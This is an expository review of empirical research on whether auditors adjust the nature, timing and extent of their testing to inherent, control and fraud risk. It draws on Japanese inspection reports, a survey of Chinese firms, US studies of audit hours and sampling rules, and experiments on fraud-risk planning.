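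Inspectors in Japan still find auditors who identify a risk correctly but choose procedures that don't match it closely enough. *Individual Audit Engagements* (2026), published by the Certified Public Accountants and Auditing Oversight Board (CPAAOB), which inspects the country's audit firms, describes many such cases. It covers only deficient work, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The CPAAOB also treats undocumented tests as not performed, which may make some audits look less responsive to risk than they were.

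### Ten smaller firms in China

Luo reached the ten Chinese firms through personal contacts and obtained data on 113 clients. The analysis covered the 104 that were manufacturers. The firms rated each client's inherent risk from 1 to 9 for the whole company, for sales and receivables, and for inventory. Because three firms seemed to rate more harshly or more leniently than the rest, Luo shifted their ratings to match the overall average. This removes differences in rating habits, but also any real difference in how risky those firms' clients were.

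The next table compares higher-risk clients, those rated above 3, with the others. The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if risk made no difference. It comes from an analysis that also accounted for whether the client was large or small.

| | Lower-risk clients | Higher-risk clients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of main substantive tests for receivables | 4.42 | 3.98 | 0.052 |
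| Junior staff's share of audit hours | 36.8% | 55.1% | 0.0002 |
| Senior staff's share of audit hours | 36.3% | 23.0% | 0.0002 |
| Materiality, as a share of the client's assets | 0.45% | 0.27% | 0.015 |
| Threshold for recording an error, as a share of assets | 0.32% | 0.07% | 0.084 |
| Share of detected errors, by value, that the client corrected | 97.4% | 80.4% | 0.004 |

Riskier clients received slightly fewer kinds of substantive test for receivables. No other measure of the number of tests or their share of audit hours differed significantly with risk, in receivables or in inventory. But the form had space for only the five most time-consuming procedures of each type, so a client with fifteen tests would look the same as one with five. With averages around 4, many clients must have been at or near the limit. Luo also measured the extent of testing as a share of total hours, so, as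 in Mock and Wright's study, any increase that applied to the whole audit would be missed.

Luo then compared the kinds of procedures auditors used. For receivables, auditors of riskier clients relied less on asking the client's staff how controls worked and more on watching the controls in use, which is the stronger test. They also traced more transactions through the records. These were three of 20 comparisons across the two areas, and they were significant only at the 10% level. At that level, chance alone would produce about two significant differences in 20 comparisons. Luo reasonably concluded that the procedures were much the same for both groups.

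Some of the reported hours look unreliable. Substantive tests of receivables took an average of 45% of all audit hours at small clients and 10% at large ones. Luo's test statistics imply a wider spread around these averages than is possible if every share is between 0% and 100%, so some auditors apparently reported more hours for a few receivables tests than for the entire audit. Errors like this make a real response to risk harder to detect.

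### More junior staff, but perhaps more hours

In Luo's data, juniors had two years' experience or less, and seniors ranked between them and the managers. The shift from senior to junior staff at riskier clients is the opposite of what auditors are supposed to do. Firms could have taken experienced people off risky audits, or kept them and added juniors, either of which could explain the percentages.

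Luo's analysis of hours, which controlled for client size and differences between audit firms, supports the second explanation. For a client of median size, with assets of about RMB 103 million, the results imply around 80% more junior hours if the client was higher-risk, and almost no change in senior hours. If a low-risk audit takes 100 hours, 37 of them by juniors, an 80% increase in junior hours adds about 30 hours. The juniors' share of the total then rises from 37% to about half, without anyone else working less.

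In the same analysis, total hours were about 30% higher at higher-risk clients. This difference was not statistically significant, and with only 69 clients, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% fewer hours to almost 90% more. The simple averages were closer, at 602 hours for higher-risk large clients and 584 for other large clients, and 73 and 70 for small clients. The data are too imprecise to show whether riskier clients got more testing overall, so Luo's conclusion that auditors did not adjust their programs is too strong as far as hours are concerned.

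Luo suggested that auditors may respond to risk with more routine, repetitive work, which juniors can do. There is a hint of this in the Japanese data, where partners and managers worked a slightly smaller share of the receivables hours at clients with poor monitoring of controls or weak ethical standards (correlations of −0.14 and −0.17). Extra junior hours are useful for catching ordinary mistakes in a large number of invoices, but less useful for checking a judgment, such as whether a major customer will ever pay.

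### Stricter thresholds for errors

The Chinese auditors did set lower thresholds for errors when risk was higher. In Luo's study, auditors require a correction for errors above the materiality level and write down errors above the posting threshold. For a client with RMB 100 million in assets, the averages imply that materiality falls from RMB 450,000 at lower risk to RMB 270,000 at higher risk, and the posting threshold falls from RMB 320,000 to RMB 70,000.

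Part of this difference may come from client size. Thresholds were a smaller percentage of assets at large clients, and 62% of higher-risk clients were large, compared with 42% of the others. Luo controlled for size only by splitting clients into two groups, and the large group ranged from medium-sized to very large companies. Among small clients, average materiality was 0.47% at higher risk and 0.57% at lower risk, but the difference was not significant.

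Luo suggested that stricter materiality thresholds may make up for tests that don't respond to risk, but they can do so only for errors the tests have already found. Lower materiality also calls for more testing. If the tolerable error in the sampling formula falls by 40%, as materiality does here, a sample of 60 items has to grow to 100. An auditor who still tests only 60 has about a 17% chance of missing an error of the new tolerable size, compared with 5% for a sample of 100.

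Still, auditors had a good reason to record smaller errors at riskier clients, because these clients resisted corrections more. The riskier clients corrected 80% of the errors by value, compared with 97% at the other clients. An auditor who expects an argument over each correction needs a full record of the small errors, which may add up to a material one.

### Few very risky clients

Most clients in both countries had low or moderate ratings. In Japan, the averages were about 30 out of 100 for inherent risk and 37 for control risk. Among the Chinese manufacturers, even the higher-risk group averaged 4.8 out of 9 for overall risk, which is below the middle of the scale. Luo asked each firm for 15 to 20 high-risk clients and as many low-risk ones. The firms supplied between 4 and 16 manufacturers each, and only three of the 104 had an overall rating above 7. Partners told Luo they don't accept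 clients they consider very risky.

Auditors can respond to risk by turning away a dangerous client, but these decisions do not appear in a study of audit programs because a rejected client has no program. If auditors expand testing sharply only when risk is very high, a sample without very risky clients will show little change in testing. The narrower range of risk also lowers R².

When audit firms refuse some risky clients, the relationship between risk and testing can look weaker than it is. Suppose a firm accepts a company with aggressive managers only if a partner knows them well and trusts the finance director. The form records that the managers are aggressive but leaves out what reassured the partner. In the data, the company looks like a risky client that received an ordinary amount of testing, but the partner had reason not to plan more.

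Tests that compare one year with the next can lose clients from the sample in a similar way. If an audit firm resigns when a client's risk jumps, it has no audit of that client the following year to compare. Fukukawa and colleagues dropped 15 of their original 300 engagements because the company was no longer a client or had only one year of data. Some of these may have been the cases where risk changed most.

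Even so, the remaining clients differed enough to need quite different amounts of testing. For the $1 million of receivables in the earlier example, with acceptable audit risk at 5%, the formula gives a sample of 12 items if inherent and control risk are both 0.3, and 32 if both are 0.5. Ratings on a form are not exact probabilities, but a move from low to moderate risk should have changed the plan.

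## Audit hours and sample sizes: where a response to risk was found

The Chinese auditors Luo studied ran much the same tests at riskier clients, but their junior staff seem to have spent more time on them. Researchers studying audit hours in the United States found a clearer response to risk. Their work is the best evidence that auditors don't ignore their own risk ratings.

### Hours at 249 American clients

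In *The Production of Audit Services*, O'Keefe, Simunic and Stein (1994) studied the hours that one large international firm spent on 249 clients. They found that junior and senior staff worked more hours on clients with higher inherent risk.

Client size affects hours much more than risk does, so researchers have to control for it. *An Exploratory Analysis of the Determinants of Audit Engagement Resource Allocations* (Bell, Knechel and Willingham, 1994) measured the effect of size in the same 249 audits. The smallest tenth of clients had average assets of $1.3 million and took 257 hours each. The largest tenth averaged $1 billion and took 5,700 hours. With both figures on a logarithmic scale, assets alone accounted for 76% of the variation in hours, and a client with twice the assets took about 36% more hours.

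Risk could still explain some of the variation in hours among clients of similar size. Among clients with around $10 million in assets, the average audit took 527 hours, with a standard deviation of 224. Junior staff also worked a larger share of the hours at the largest clients (55%) than at the smallest (32%). This may explain part of the larger junior share at Luo's riskier clients, since more of those were large.

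O'Keefe and colleagues had a weak measure of inherent risk. The partner rated each client's risk only as above or below average, and did so after the audit, when the partner already knew how the work had gone. Suppose a firm plans 500 hours for each of 100 similar clients, without considering risk. The auditors find errors at 30 of the clients and spend an extra 100 hours at each one following them up. If the partners later rate those 30 clients as riskier than average, the data will show 600 hours at risky clients and 500 at the others, even though risk had no effect on the planned hours.

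Auditors should follow up errors, but the audit risk model is a rule for deciding, before any errors are found, how much to test. Risk ratings made after errors are found can't show whether auditors followed that rule.

The crude rating could also make the link between risk and hours look weaker than it was. If risk follows a bell curve, splitting clients into above and below average cuts its correlation with hours by about 20%. The bias from hindsight could easily be larger than that.

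In *An Analysis Of Firm Level Auditor Tenure On Audit Hours*, Gist (2008) repeated the analysis on 75 public companies that four international firms audited in 1991. Hours again depended on the client's size, complexity and risk, and the equations accounted for 58% to 78% of the variation. Gist measured risk by facts such as the client's return on assets, so a partner's hindsight could not have produced the link. But an unprofitable company may take longer to audit for reasons unrelated to the auditor's view of risk.

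Gist left out how far auditors relied on the client's controls because a related 1994 study by Stein and colleagues had found no significant link between that reliance and audit hours. Auditors may still have responded to control risk, because they have to test strong controls before relying on them. If this adds 30 hours of control tests and saves 30 hours of substantive tests, total hours stay the same even though the plan has changed.

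### Ratings made before the audit

Bedard and Johnstone (2004) avoided much of the hindsight problem in *Earnings manipulation risk, corporate governance risk, and auditors' planning and pricing decisions*. They compared the hours planned for each audit with risk ratings that partners made when the firm was deciding whether to keep the client. Errors found during an audit cannot raise the hours planned for it, but a difficult audit the year before could raise both the rating and the planned hours.

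Partners planned more effort and higher billing rates for clients that seemed likely to manipulate their earnings. Both increases were larger when the client also had weak corporate governance, such as a board that did little to restrain its managers.

The sampling formula in the earlier receivables example would not produce this pattern, because doubling inherent risk adds the same number of items regardless of control risk. The partners apparently made the sensible judgment that aggressive managers are more dangerous when no one monitors them.

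Auditors can also respond to risk by charging more per hour. A higher rate may pay for more experienced staff, but it may also only compensate the firm for possible lawsuits, which does not help find errors. *Auditors' Perceived Business Risk and Audit Fees* (Bell, Landsman and Shackelford, 2001) examined hours and hourly fees separately in 422 audits by a large international firm. High business risk increased the number of hours but not the fee per hour, so the extra fees paid for more work.

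Bell, Doogar and Solomon (2008), in *Audit Labor Usage and Fees under Business Risk Auditing*, found a similar response in 165 audits from 2002. The firm that did the audits had adopted the practice of studying a client's strategy, industry and operations in depth before allocating staff. Staff at every rank worked more hours when the auditors rated business risk higher, which is closer to what the standards require than the pattern in China.

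The firm also charged riskier new clients more for the same number of hours. It did not do this for riskier existing clients, where its main response was to work extra hours.

Business risk is broader than inherent risk because it usually includes the risk that the audit will cost the audit firm money or damage its reputation. A company close to bankruptcy may have accurate books, but its investors are more likely to sue if the auditor misses something. The audit firm can reasonably respond by accepting less audit risk. In the receivables example, with inherent and control risk at the maximum, cutting acceptable audit risk from 5% to 2.5% raises the sample from 60 items to 74. Hours that rise with business risk may therefore reflect the auditor's concern about being sued as well as the likelihood of errors.

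### Evidence, timing and hours in revenue audits

Blay and colleagues used the ratings in the audit risk model itself and examined the nature, timing and extent of testing together. They randomly selected 78 clients from the archives of one office of a large firm and studied one audit of each from between 1996 and 1999. Most of the office's clients were technology companies. They studied only the audit of revenue, which the firm's partners considered especially risky.

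The auditors rated inherent and control risk as low, medium or high, which the researchers coded as 1, 2 and 3. To measure the nature of the tests, the researchers scored each one by the source of its evidence. A letter sent directly from a bank to the auditor scored 3, a bank statement obtained from the client scored 2, and a document prepared by the client scored 1. They averaged the scores across the program.

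The next table shows how much each part of the plan changes when a rating rises by one step. The equations include both ratings, client size, industry, public or private ownership, the length of the relationship, and the other two parts of the plan.

| Part of the plan | Average | Inherent risk, one step higher | Control risk, one step higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence, from 1 to 3 | 1.67 | +0.21 (p = 0.007) | −0.05 (p = 0.55) |
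| Share of revenue testing done at year end | 83.5% | +3.4 points (p = 0.11) | −0.3 points (p = 0.90) |
| Revenue's share of all audit hours | 8.2% | +0.8 points (p = 0.31) | +3.6 points (p < 0.0001) |

Two of these effects are large. In a 1,000-hour audit, a client with high control risk would get about 71 more hours of revenue work than one with low control risk, compared with an average of 82 hours. Moving inherent risk from low to high raises the evidence score by 0.42. In a program of ten tests, that is roughly equivalent to replacing two checks of the client's own documents with direct confirmations from outsiders.

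The effect of control risk is also too strong to attribute to chance. Judging by the published results, control risk alone explained about a third of the variation in revenue's share of hours that the other factors left unexplained. This figure may understate the response because the hours include tests of controls. Auditors often cut back those tests when they expect the controls to fail, so substantive testing may have risen by more than the combined hours did.

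The timing of audit work responded less to risk. The equations explained about 75% of the variation in timing, but risk contributed less than one percentage point of that. Each extra year that the firm had audited a client moved 1.1 points of the revenue work away from year end, so three more years with a client offset a one-step increase in inherent risk.

When the researchers left out control risk, each step up in inherent risk was associated with a 2.4-point increase in revenue's share of audit hours (p = 0.003). The two risk ratings had a correlation of 0.75, so it is hard to tell which one the auditors were responding to.

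Blay and colleagues also multiplied the ratings, as the audit risk model does. The product predicted hours but not the strength of the evidence. A client with high inherent risk and low control risk scores 3, and so does a client with the opposite ratings. According to the table, auditors would collect much stronger evidence at the first client and spend many more hours on revenue at the second. A researcher who knew only the product would see equally risky clients with quite different plans, and might conclude that the plans had little to do with risk.

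### Errors in the published paper

The paper's text and tables don't match. In the text, one step of control risk changed the extent of testing by +58 and one step of inherent risk by −34. Revenue's share of all hours cannot change by 58, so these numbers probably come from an earlier analysis of the hours themselves. Blay and colleagues concluded from the negative figure that auditors collected stronger evidence at clients with high inherent risk instead of doing more tests, but the tables don't show that substitution.

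The notes under the tables also reverse the evidence scale, giving outside evidence a score of 1, which would mean that auditors collected weaker evidence when inherent risk was higher. The scale in the main text is more plausible because auditors do most of their tests on the client's own records and the average score was only 1.67.

The text and tables agree that evidence scores rose with inherent risk and hours rose with control risk, but the exact sizes of these increases are less certain. The sample was also narrow. The auditors all came from one office, and their shared training and habits make their ratings easier to compare but may make their response unusual. Blay and colleagues described the clients as high-risk, but auditors rated at least half of them low on both risks.

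### Sampling rules at the largest firms

Audit firms also build a response to risk into their rules for choosing sample sizes. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed sampling experts at the national offices of the four largest audit firms (the Big Four) and two other international firms. Each firm varies its required confidence level, the chance that the sample will reveal an error of the tolerable size. One firm requires only 30% if inherent and control risk are low and analytical procedures work well, but 95% if there are significant risks, control risk is high and analytical procedures are ineffective.

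The confidence levels below come from the survey. The sample sizes are calculated from them for the earlier $1 million of receivables, assuming a tolerable error of $50,000 and no expected errors.

| Firm | Confidence required | Smallest sample | Largest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–95% | 7 | 60 |
| 2 | 63–95% | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 50–96% | 14 | 64 |
| 4 | 40–95% | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | 33–95% | 8 | 60 |
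| 6 | 50–95% | 14 | 60 |

The firms set similar sample sizes for the riskiest accounts but different ones for the safest. Firm 1's largest sample is more than eight times its smallest, while firm 2's is only three times its smallest. Actual samples would differ further because some firms plan for errors and others assume there will be none. The experts said most samples for tests of balances and transactions contained 10 to 100 items.

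Minimum sample sizes weaken the response to risk when risk is low. One firm required auditors to test at least 25 items for revenue in audits under PCAOB standards. For an account 20 times the tolerable error, the formula calls for fewer than 25 items whenever the required confidence is below about 71%. Those accounts would all get the same sample size, so a researcher comparing them would find no response to risk.

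The rules for testing controls also leave auditors less room to respond to risk. One firm typically required 90% confidence, expected no failures and tolerated a failure rate of 10%, which gives a sample of 22 items for every control. None of the six firms used different sampling rules for public and private clients when testing balances and transactions, although audits of public companies usually expose the auditor to more lawsuits and inspections. If auditors spend more hours on clients that could cost them money, at least some of the extra hours probably go to work that the sampling formula doesn't determine, such as extra tests or closer review by partners.

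### When the rating follows the sample

A firm's sampling rule can ensure that sample sizes follow the risk ratings even when the ratings don't reflect the actual risk. Suppose an auditor has time to check only 14 receivables, and enters 0.5 for inherent risk and 0.2 for control risk because those ratings produce a sample of 14. The sample in the working papers will still match the ratings perfectly.

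Elder, Akresh, Glover and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Sampling Research*, reviewed earlier work and concluded that auditors may underestimate risk, and the assurance they need, so that they can test less. They cautioned that some of this research predated the current risk assessment standards.

*A Longitudinal Field Investigation of Auditor Risk Assessments and Sample Size Decisions* (Elder and Allen, 2003) compared auditors' risk ratings and sample sizes at two dates. If ratings and sample sizes both fall in such a comparison, clients may have become safer, or auditors may have lowered the ratings to justify cheaper audits. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a measure of risk that the auditor didn't choose, such as the number of errors in the client's books.

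Durney, Elder and Glover (2014), in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, measured errors in 160 samples from a large firm after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for US public companies and created the PCAOB. Errors were smaller and less frequent than in earlier research, yet samples were significantly larger, so something other than rising error rates must have driven the increase, perhaps the new rules and inspections. A general increase is also little evidence of whether auditors distinguish between clients, because a firm could raise the average by adding 20 items to every sample without changing how it responds to risk.

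### More hours on the same tests

Auditors can spend more time on a risky client without changing the list of tests. They can send 60 letters instead of 30, ask a manager to check the results, or spend longer on each unexpected answer. Measuring hours will therefore show a response to risk that counting tests would miss. Luo also cites a 1997 experiment on fraud risk in which Zimbelman found that auditors put more effort into the same procedures.

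A larger sample may be enough when a client's bookkeeping is careless. It reduces what the PCAOB calls sampling risk, which comes from examining only some items. But it does not reduce nonsampling risk, which comes from everything else, such as using an unsuitable test.

Suppose the $1 million of receivables includes one fictitious debt of $50,000, and there is a 20% chance that an accomplice will answer the auditor's letter and confirm the debt. The table compares three plans. In the last one, the auditor also looks for later payments from each selected customer, which would expose half of the false debts that the letters miss.

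| Plan | Chance of missing the false debt |
|---|---|
| 60 items, letters only | 24% |
| 120 items, letters only | 20% |
| 60 items, letters and later payments | 14.5% |

Doubling the number of letters barely helps, because the auditor was already likely to select the false debt. Adding a different test helps more and may take less time. A link between risk and audit hours is therefore good evidence that auditors respond to risk, but weaker evidence that they respond well.

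### Comparing clients and following one client

Blay and colleagues had only one audit for each client, so they compared different clients, as did O'Keefe, Gist, Bell and their colleagues. These are all level tests, which an audit firm can pass without updating its plans as long as its clients' risk changes slowly.

Old audit plans can stay correlated with clients' current risk for years. Suppose clients' risk in one year has a correlation of 0.9 with their risk the year before, and that each year's change doesn't depend on earlier ones. After six years, the correlation with the original risk is still 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The link between risk and testing at a firm that had never updated its plans would still be just over half as strong as at a firm that updated them every year. Six years is about the average time that the firm in Blay and colleagues' study had audited its clients, and their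 sample included no first-year audits.

These results can therefore be right even if auditors rarely revise a plan when a client's risk changes, as Mock and Wright found in 1993. Auditors should need less time once they know a client, but Gist found no convincing evidence that later audits took fewer hours. The auditors may have had little left to learn after the first year, or they may have kept using the old budget without revising it.

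## Fraud risk and other warning signs: more testing or different tests

Extra hours on familiar tests work best against accidental errors, which nobody plans around the audit. A manager who invents a sale has good reason to plan around it, and may have watched the same firm run the same tests for years. *Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities* (Shibano, 1990) models this difference by separating nonstrategic audit risk, which comes from accidental misstatements, from strategic audit risk, which comes from deliberate ones. With strategic risk, the client and the auditor each act on what they expect the other to do. A published critique, *Discussion of Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities* (1990), questioned the model's fixed payoffs and how much it assumed each side knew about the other, but the distinction between the two risks doesn't depend on those assumptions.

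### Hiding an error where the auditor isn't looking

The two kinds of risk can call for opposite changes in testing. Suppose an auditor can check 60 items across two accounts, each with a balance 20 times the tolerable error. Accidental errors of the tolerable size occur in receivables in 30% of audits and in prepaid expenses in 5%. Under the sampling formula used earlier, the auditor misses the fewest accidental errors by testing 48 items in receivables and 12 in prepaid expenses. The table compares this with an even split.

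| Items in receivables and prepaid expenses | Accidental errors missed per 100 audits | Chance of missing a false entry in prepaid expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 48 and 12 | 5.5 | 55% |
| 30 and 30 | 7.8 | 22% |

A manager who can guess the first split will put the false entry in prepaid expenses, so an auditor who is worried about fraud has a good reason to test safe-looking accounts more than their risk ratings alone would warrant. An archival study would then find a weaker link between risk ratings and testing, even though the auditor had thought carefully about risk.

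Auditors don't seem to consider how managers might exploit their testing choices unless someone prompts them. In a game Bowlin (2011) ran for *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk*, some participants played auditors, who divided resources among several accounts, and others played managers, who could misstate the balances. The managers misstated accounts with a low risk of ordinary error more often than those with a high risk. When Bowlin asked the auditors to predict what managers would expect and how they would respond, the auditors put more resources into the low-risk accounts. In Bowlin's dissertation, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, nearly all of the extra effort went to those accounts.

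A game leaves out most of what an auditor knows about a real client, such as who can post entries to which account, but it does show that people playing managers notice where the auditor is looking. Auditors may be able to use this to deter fraud, since research described in the University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* suggests that managers may be less willing to commit fraud if they expect the auditor to anticipate their moves.

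### Unexplained movements in the accounts

Auditors often see a warning sign, such as a large gap between the client's figures and what the auditors expected, before they know whether it points to fraud or to a mistake. In *Analytical procedures and audit-planning decisions*, Glover, Jiambalvo and Kennedy (2000) gave 67 auditors a hypothetical client with such a gap and management's explanation for it, and let them revise a preliminary audit plan. The researchers varied how much independent evidence supported the explanation and whether managers had an explicit incentive to misstate the results.

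Under auditing standards, the auditors should have revised the plan whenever the explanation had little support. According to the *Journal of Accountancy*'s summary of the experiment (2001), 25% of auditors revised their plans when managers had no explicit incentive to misstate the results. When managers had one, 56% increased their tests. The other 44% left testing as it was, despite a large unexplained movement, a motive and almost no corroboration.

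The auditors apparently found the lack of a motive reassuring. It does make fraud somewhat less likely, but an accidental error needs no motive, and the gap in the figures was the same in both cases.

The percentages are rough because each of the four groups had only about 17 auditors. The true share behind the 56% could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Glover and colleagues also left open whether this reluctance makes audits less effective, since the original plan might sometimes be enough. But the result fits Bedard's finding in real audit files that auditors attributed few of their added tests to analytical review. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) raised similar concerns in its 1996–97 risk alert, which drew on lawsuits and failed audits. It warned that auditors accepted managers' statements without corroboration and failed to revise their procedures.

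### Checklists and standard programs

In 1997 the AICPA issued *SAS No. 82*, which required auditors to assess the risk of fraud and plan the audit accordingly. *The Effects of SAS No. 82 on Auditors' Attention to Fraud Risk* (Zimbelman, 1997) tested this requirement in an experiment conducted before the standard came out. Auditors who had to give a separate rating for fraud risk planned more hours but did not choose different kinds of tests. In a later replication, auditors who had worked under the standard made plans that were more sensitive to fraud risk factors.

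Audit firms responded to the standard with long checklists of warning signs. In a Brigham Young University news release, Zimbelman said the checklists made auditors focus too much on executives' attitudes and character.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, tested whether a standard risk checklist and a standard audit program helped auditors. Sixty-nine auditors assessed the risk of fraud and designed an audit program for a case based on a real fraud from a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforcement action. Only some were given the checklist. Some were given the standard program to work from, and the rest started from scratch. A panel of experts validated the benchmark used to judge the auditors' tests.

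Both aids made the auditors perform worse. Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it, even though the case contained a fraud. The experiment did not establish why, but a long checklist may collect many reassuring answers alongside a few alarming ones. Auditors with the standard program designed less effective tests for the fraud than those without it. They may have anchored on the standard tests, as auditors do on last year's program.

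Auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher did not plan more effective tests either. A sample of 69 could easily miss a weak relationship, but a strong one should have shown up. Higher ratings did go with a greater desire to consult fraud specialists, which is sensible for someone who suspects fraud but doesn't know how to find it. The standard program made auditors no more willing to ask for this help, which could have made up for their weaker tests.

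### Larger samples of the wrong evidence

Auditors can take a warning seriously and still choose the wrong tests. In *How Do Audit Seniors Respond to Heightened Fraud Risk?*, Hammersley, Johnstone and Kadous (2011) asked audit seniors, who plan and supervise much of the daily work, to adapt a standard audit program for revenue. According to Goizueta Business School's summary of the experiment (2012), the 54 seniors had more than three years of experience on average, and their case included clues to a fraud based on an SEC enforcement action. The SEC had accused a company of pushing more goods onto distributors than they needed and of recording sales of goods it had not yet delivered. The scheme involved only a small group of distributors.

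One group of seniors also learned that the client's controls over recording revenue had a material weakness, meaning a serious failure. The weakness was unrelated to the fraud. The other group learned only that the control test results weren't available yet.

The seniors who knew about the weakness rated fraud risk higher and made significantly more changes to the program, but their programs were of lower quality. Most of the changes were indiscriminate increases in sample size, which added work without making the program better at finding the fraud. Few seniors tried to direct the sample or the procedures at specific risks.

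Targeting a sample may help an auditor find fraud more than enlarging it. If a company sells to 500 distributors and five took part in the scheme, a random sample of 30 has a 27% chance of including any of them, and a sample of 60 has a 47% chance. An auditor who instead picks the 20 distributors with the largest shipments in the last week of the year might well include all five. The auditor would still need a suitable test, because a distributor that took the goods can truthfully confirm the balance. Asking distributors whether they can return the goods, or checking for returns in January, is more likely to expose the scheme.

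Hammersley and colleagues were hard on the seniors in judging their programs against a fraud unrelated to the weakness the seniors had just read about, since a larger sample may have been a reasonable response to the weakness itself. The seniors also worked alone, whereas on a real audit they could have taken the problem to a manager or partner.

Auditing standards allow larger samples as a response to fraud risk, which may help explain why auditors choose them so readily. The PCAOB's earlier fraud standard, AU 316, listed larger samples as one option. It also said auditors might choose to test earlier transactions, because a revenue fraud may begin partway through the year. The usual advice when risk is high is instead to move tests closer to the closing date.

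### Testing more of a flawed process

Increasing the sample can be useless even when no one is hiding anything. Mauldin and Wolfe (2013), in *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?*, used a company that builds production systems under long contracts. It records revenue as the work progresses, using the formula

revenue to date = contract price × cost to date ÷ (cost to date + estimated cost to complete)

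For example, on a $10 million contract with $4 million spent and $6 million still to spend, the company should record $4 million of revenue. If the estimate leaves out $1 million of future costs, the company will record $4.44 million. An auditor who checks this figure against the company's own cost reports will find that they agree, because the $1 million is missing from both, and checking 100 contracts this way won't reveal the missing costs either.

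In Mauldin and Wolfe's experiment, a company's lead engineer had left and an inexperienced replacement had skipped required steps, so the cost estimates were consistently too low. The case stated plainly that revenue was systematically overstated as a result. Mauldin and Wolfe asked 81 experienced seniors at one Big Four firm whether testing a larger sample of the same cost reports would be enough. Of the 79 who leaned one way or the other, 26 (33%) thought it would. Five audit partners from different firms all said it would not be.

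People other than auditors make this error too. Mauldin and Wolfe cite a 1999 psychology experiment by Soll, in which just over 20% of people kept adding evidence from a biased source after learning that it was biased. Inexperience doesn't seem to be the cause. Four of 14 audit managers, who averaged nine years of experience, made the same mistake, though 14 people are too few for a precise comparison.

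The seniors also had to say which of two other tests they would choose if they dropped the original one. They could check the estimates against documents from suppliers and subcontractors, or ask customers to confirm how complete the work was. In one version of the case, the missing costs were in subcontractors' documents, so the cheaper document check would have worked. In the other, the engineer had failed to collect project supervisors' estimates, which no outside document contained.

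If the seniors had matched the test to the problem, far fewer should have chosen documents in the second version. Instead, 54% chose them in the first version (22 of 41) and 63% in the second (24 of 38). The difference is small enough to be chance, so there is no sign that the seniors' choice depended on whether the test could find the missing costs. This is arguably worse than the 33% result, because the case had told the seniors which costs were missing.

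A two-page tutorial on biased evidence changed the minds of 8 of the 26 seniors who had wanted a larger sample. All 8 were among the 14 who had not seen any test results. The other 12 had already seen clean results from the flawed cost reports. Clean results may therefore make a poor test harder to give up, even after training. This is a problem in practice because auditors often test controls and balances together, so they may see the results before they learn that a control has failed.

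Two thirds of the seniors in the experiment recognized that more of the same test would not be enough, but they had a ready-made list of tests and an explanation of what had gone wrong. An auditor who suspects fraud usually has much less information.

### What changed in real audits after 1997

A 2005 study of real audit files by Mock and Turner found stronger evidence that auditors respond to fraud risk. Fukukawa and colleagues contrast it with the weaker results of earlier archival studies. Mock and Turner examined two years of audits for 202 clients of three large firms after SAS No. 82 took effect. Auditors changed the audit program in response to fraud risk in about 20% of the first year's audits and 31% of the second year's, and the fraud risk factors they had documented significantly influenced that decision. The number and type of these factors were also related to changes in the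 extent of testing and in staffing, and to whether auditors added or removed procedures.

The experiments and the archival study disagree less than they appear to, because they defined a response differently. The next table shows how an auditor who responded to a warning only by doubling the sample would be classified in each.

| Study | What counted as a good response | Would doubling the sample count? |
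|---|---|---|
| Mock and Turner | Any change to the nature, timing or extent of tests, to staffing, or to the list of procedures | Yes |
| Glover and colleagues | An increase in planned tests | Yes |
| Asare and Wright | Tests that did well against the validated benchmark | Only if it helped to find the fraud |
| Hammersley and colleagues | A program suited to the fraud in the case | No, and it would lower efficiency |
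| Mauldin and Wolfe | Recognizing that a larger sample was insufficient | No |

The seniors who indiscriminately increased their samples in Hammersley and colleagues' experiment would have counted as responsive in Mock and Turner's data, so both findings can be right. Auditors who document more signs of fraud are more likely to change the audit program, but many of their changes may not help them find fraud.

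An archival study can't easily settle this, because researchers reading real audit files usually don't know whether there was any fraud to find. Researchers who write a case know what the fraud is and can judge which tests would expose it. Mock and Turner's measure also depends on what auditors wrote down. SAS No. 82 required auditors to document risk factors, and an auditor who records a fraud risk has an obvious reason to record some response to it.

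The 20% and 31% figures don't show how often auditors failed to respond, because many of the unchanged programs may have belonged to clients with few signs of fraud. The study does show that auditors responded more clearly to documented fraud risks than they had to risk in general in the early studies of receivables. This may be partly because a fraud risk factor is specific, while an inherent risk rating of "medium" gives the auditor little idea of what to change.

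### Giving auditors a specific fraud to look for

Simon (2008), in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, offered a similar explanation for Asare and Wright's result. An auditor may rate fraud risk high because the managers seem dishonest, but have no idea how they would cheat. The rating then doesn't help the auditor choose which tests to run.

Simon asked some auditors to link the warning signs to what managers were trying to achieve. For instance, a client might raise many customers' credit limits without setting aside more for bad debts. If its managers want to continue a run of rising earnings, they may be recording sales to customers who will never pay. An auditor who suspects this can test whether those customers are able to pay, which a larger sample of confirmation letters would not show.

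Auditors who received this prompt identified more of the risks relevant to the fraud, without listing more risks overall. Auditors who identified more relevant risks also chose more relevant tests, and those who identified irrelevant risks chose irrelevant tests. Hammersley and colleagues also found that programs improved as seniors identified more risk factors connected with the specific fraud. These links between risks and tests are correlations, and more capable auditors may simply be better at both. The evidence for the prompt's effect is firmer because Simon controlled who received it.

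Two other methods improved the tests themselves. In *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009) had some auditors reason about how managers might respond to the audit, and others discuss the client in groups. Judged against changes that a panel of fraud experts had identified as effective, each method led auditors to change the audit plan more effectively than they did without it, but combining the two was not significantly better than using one.

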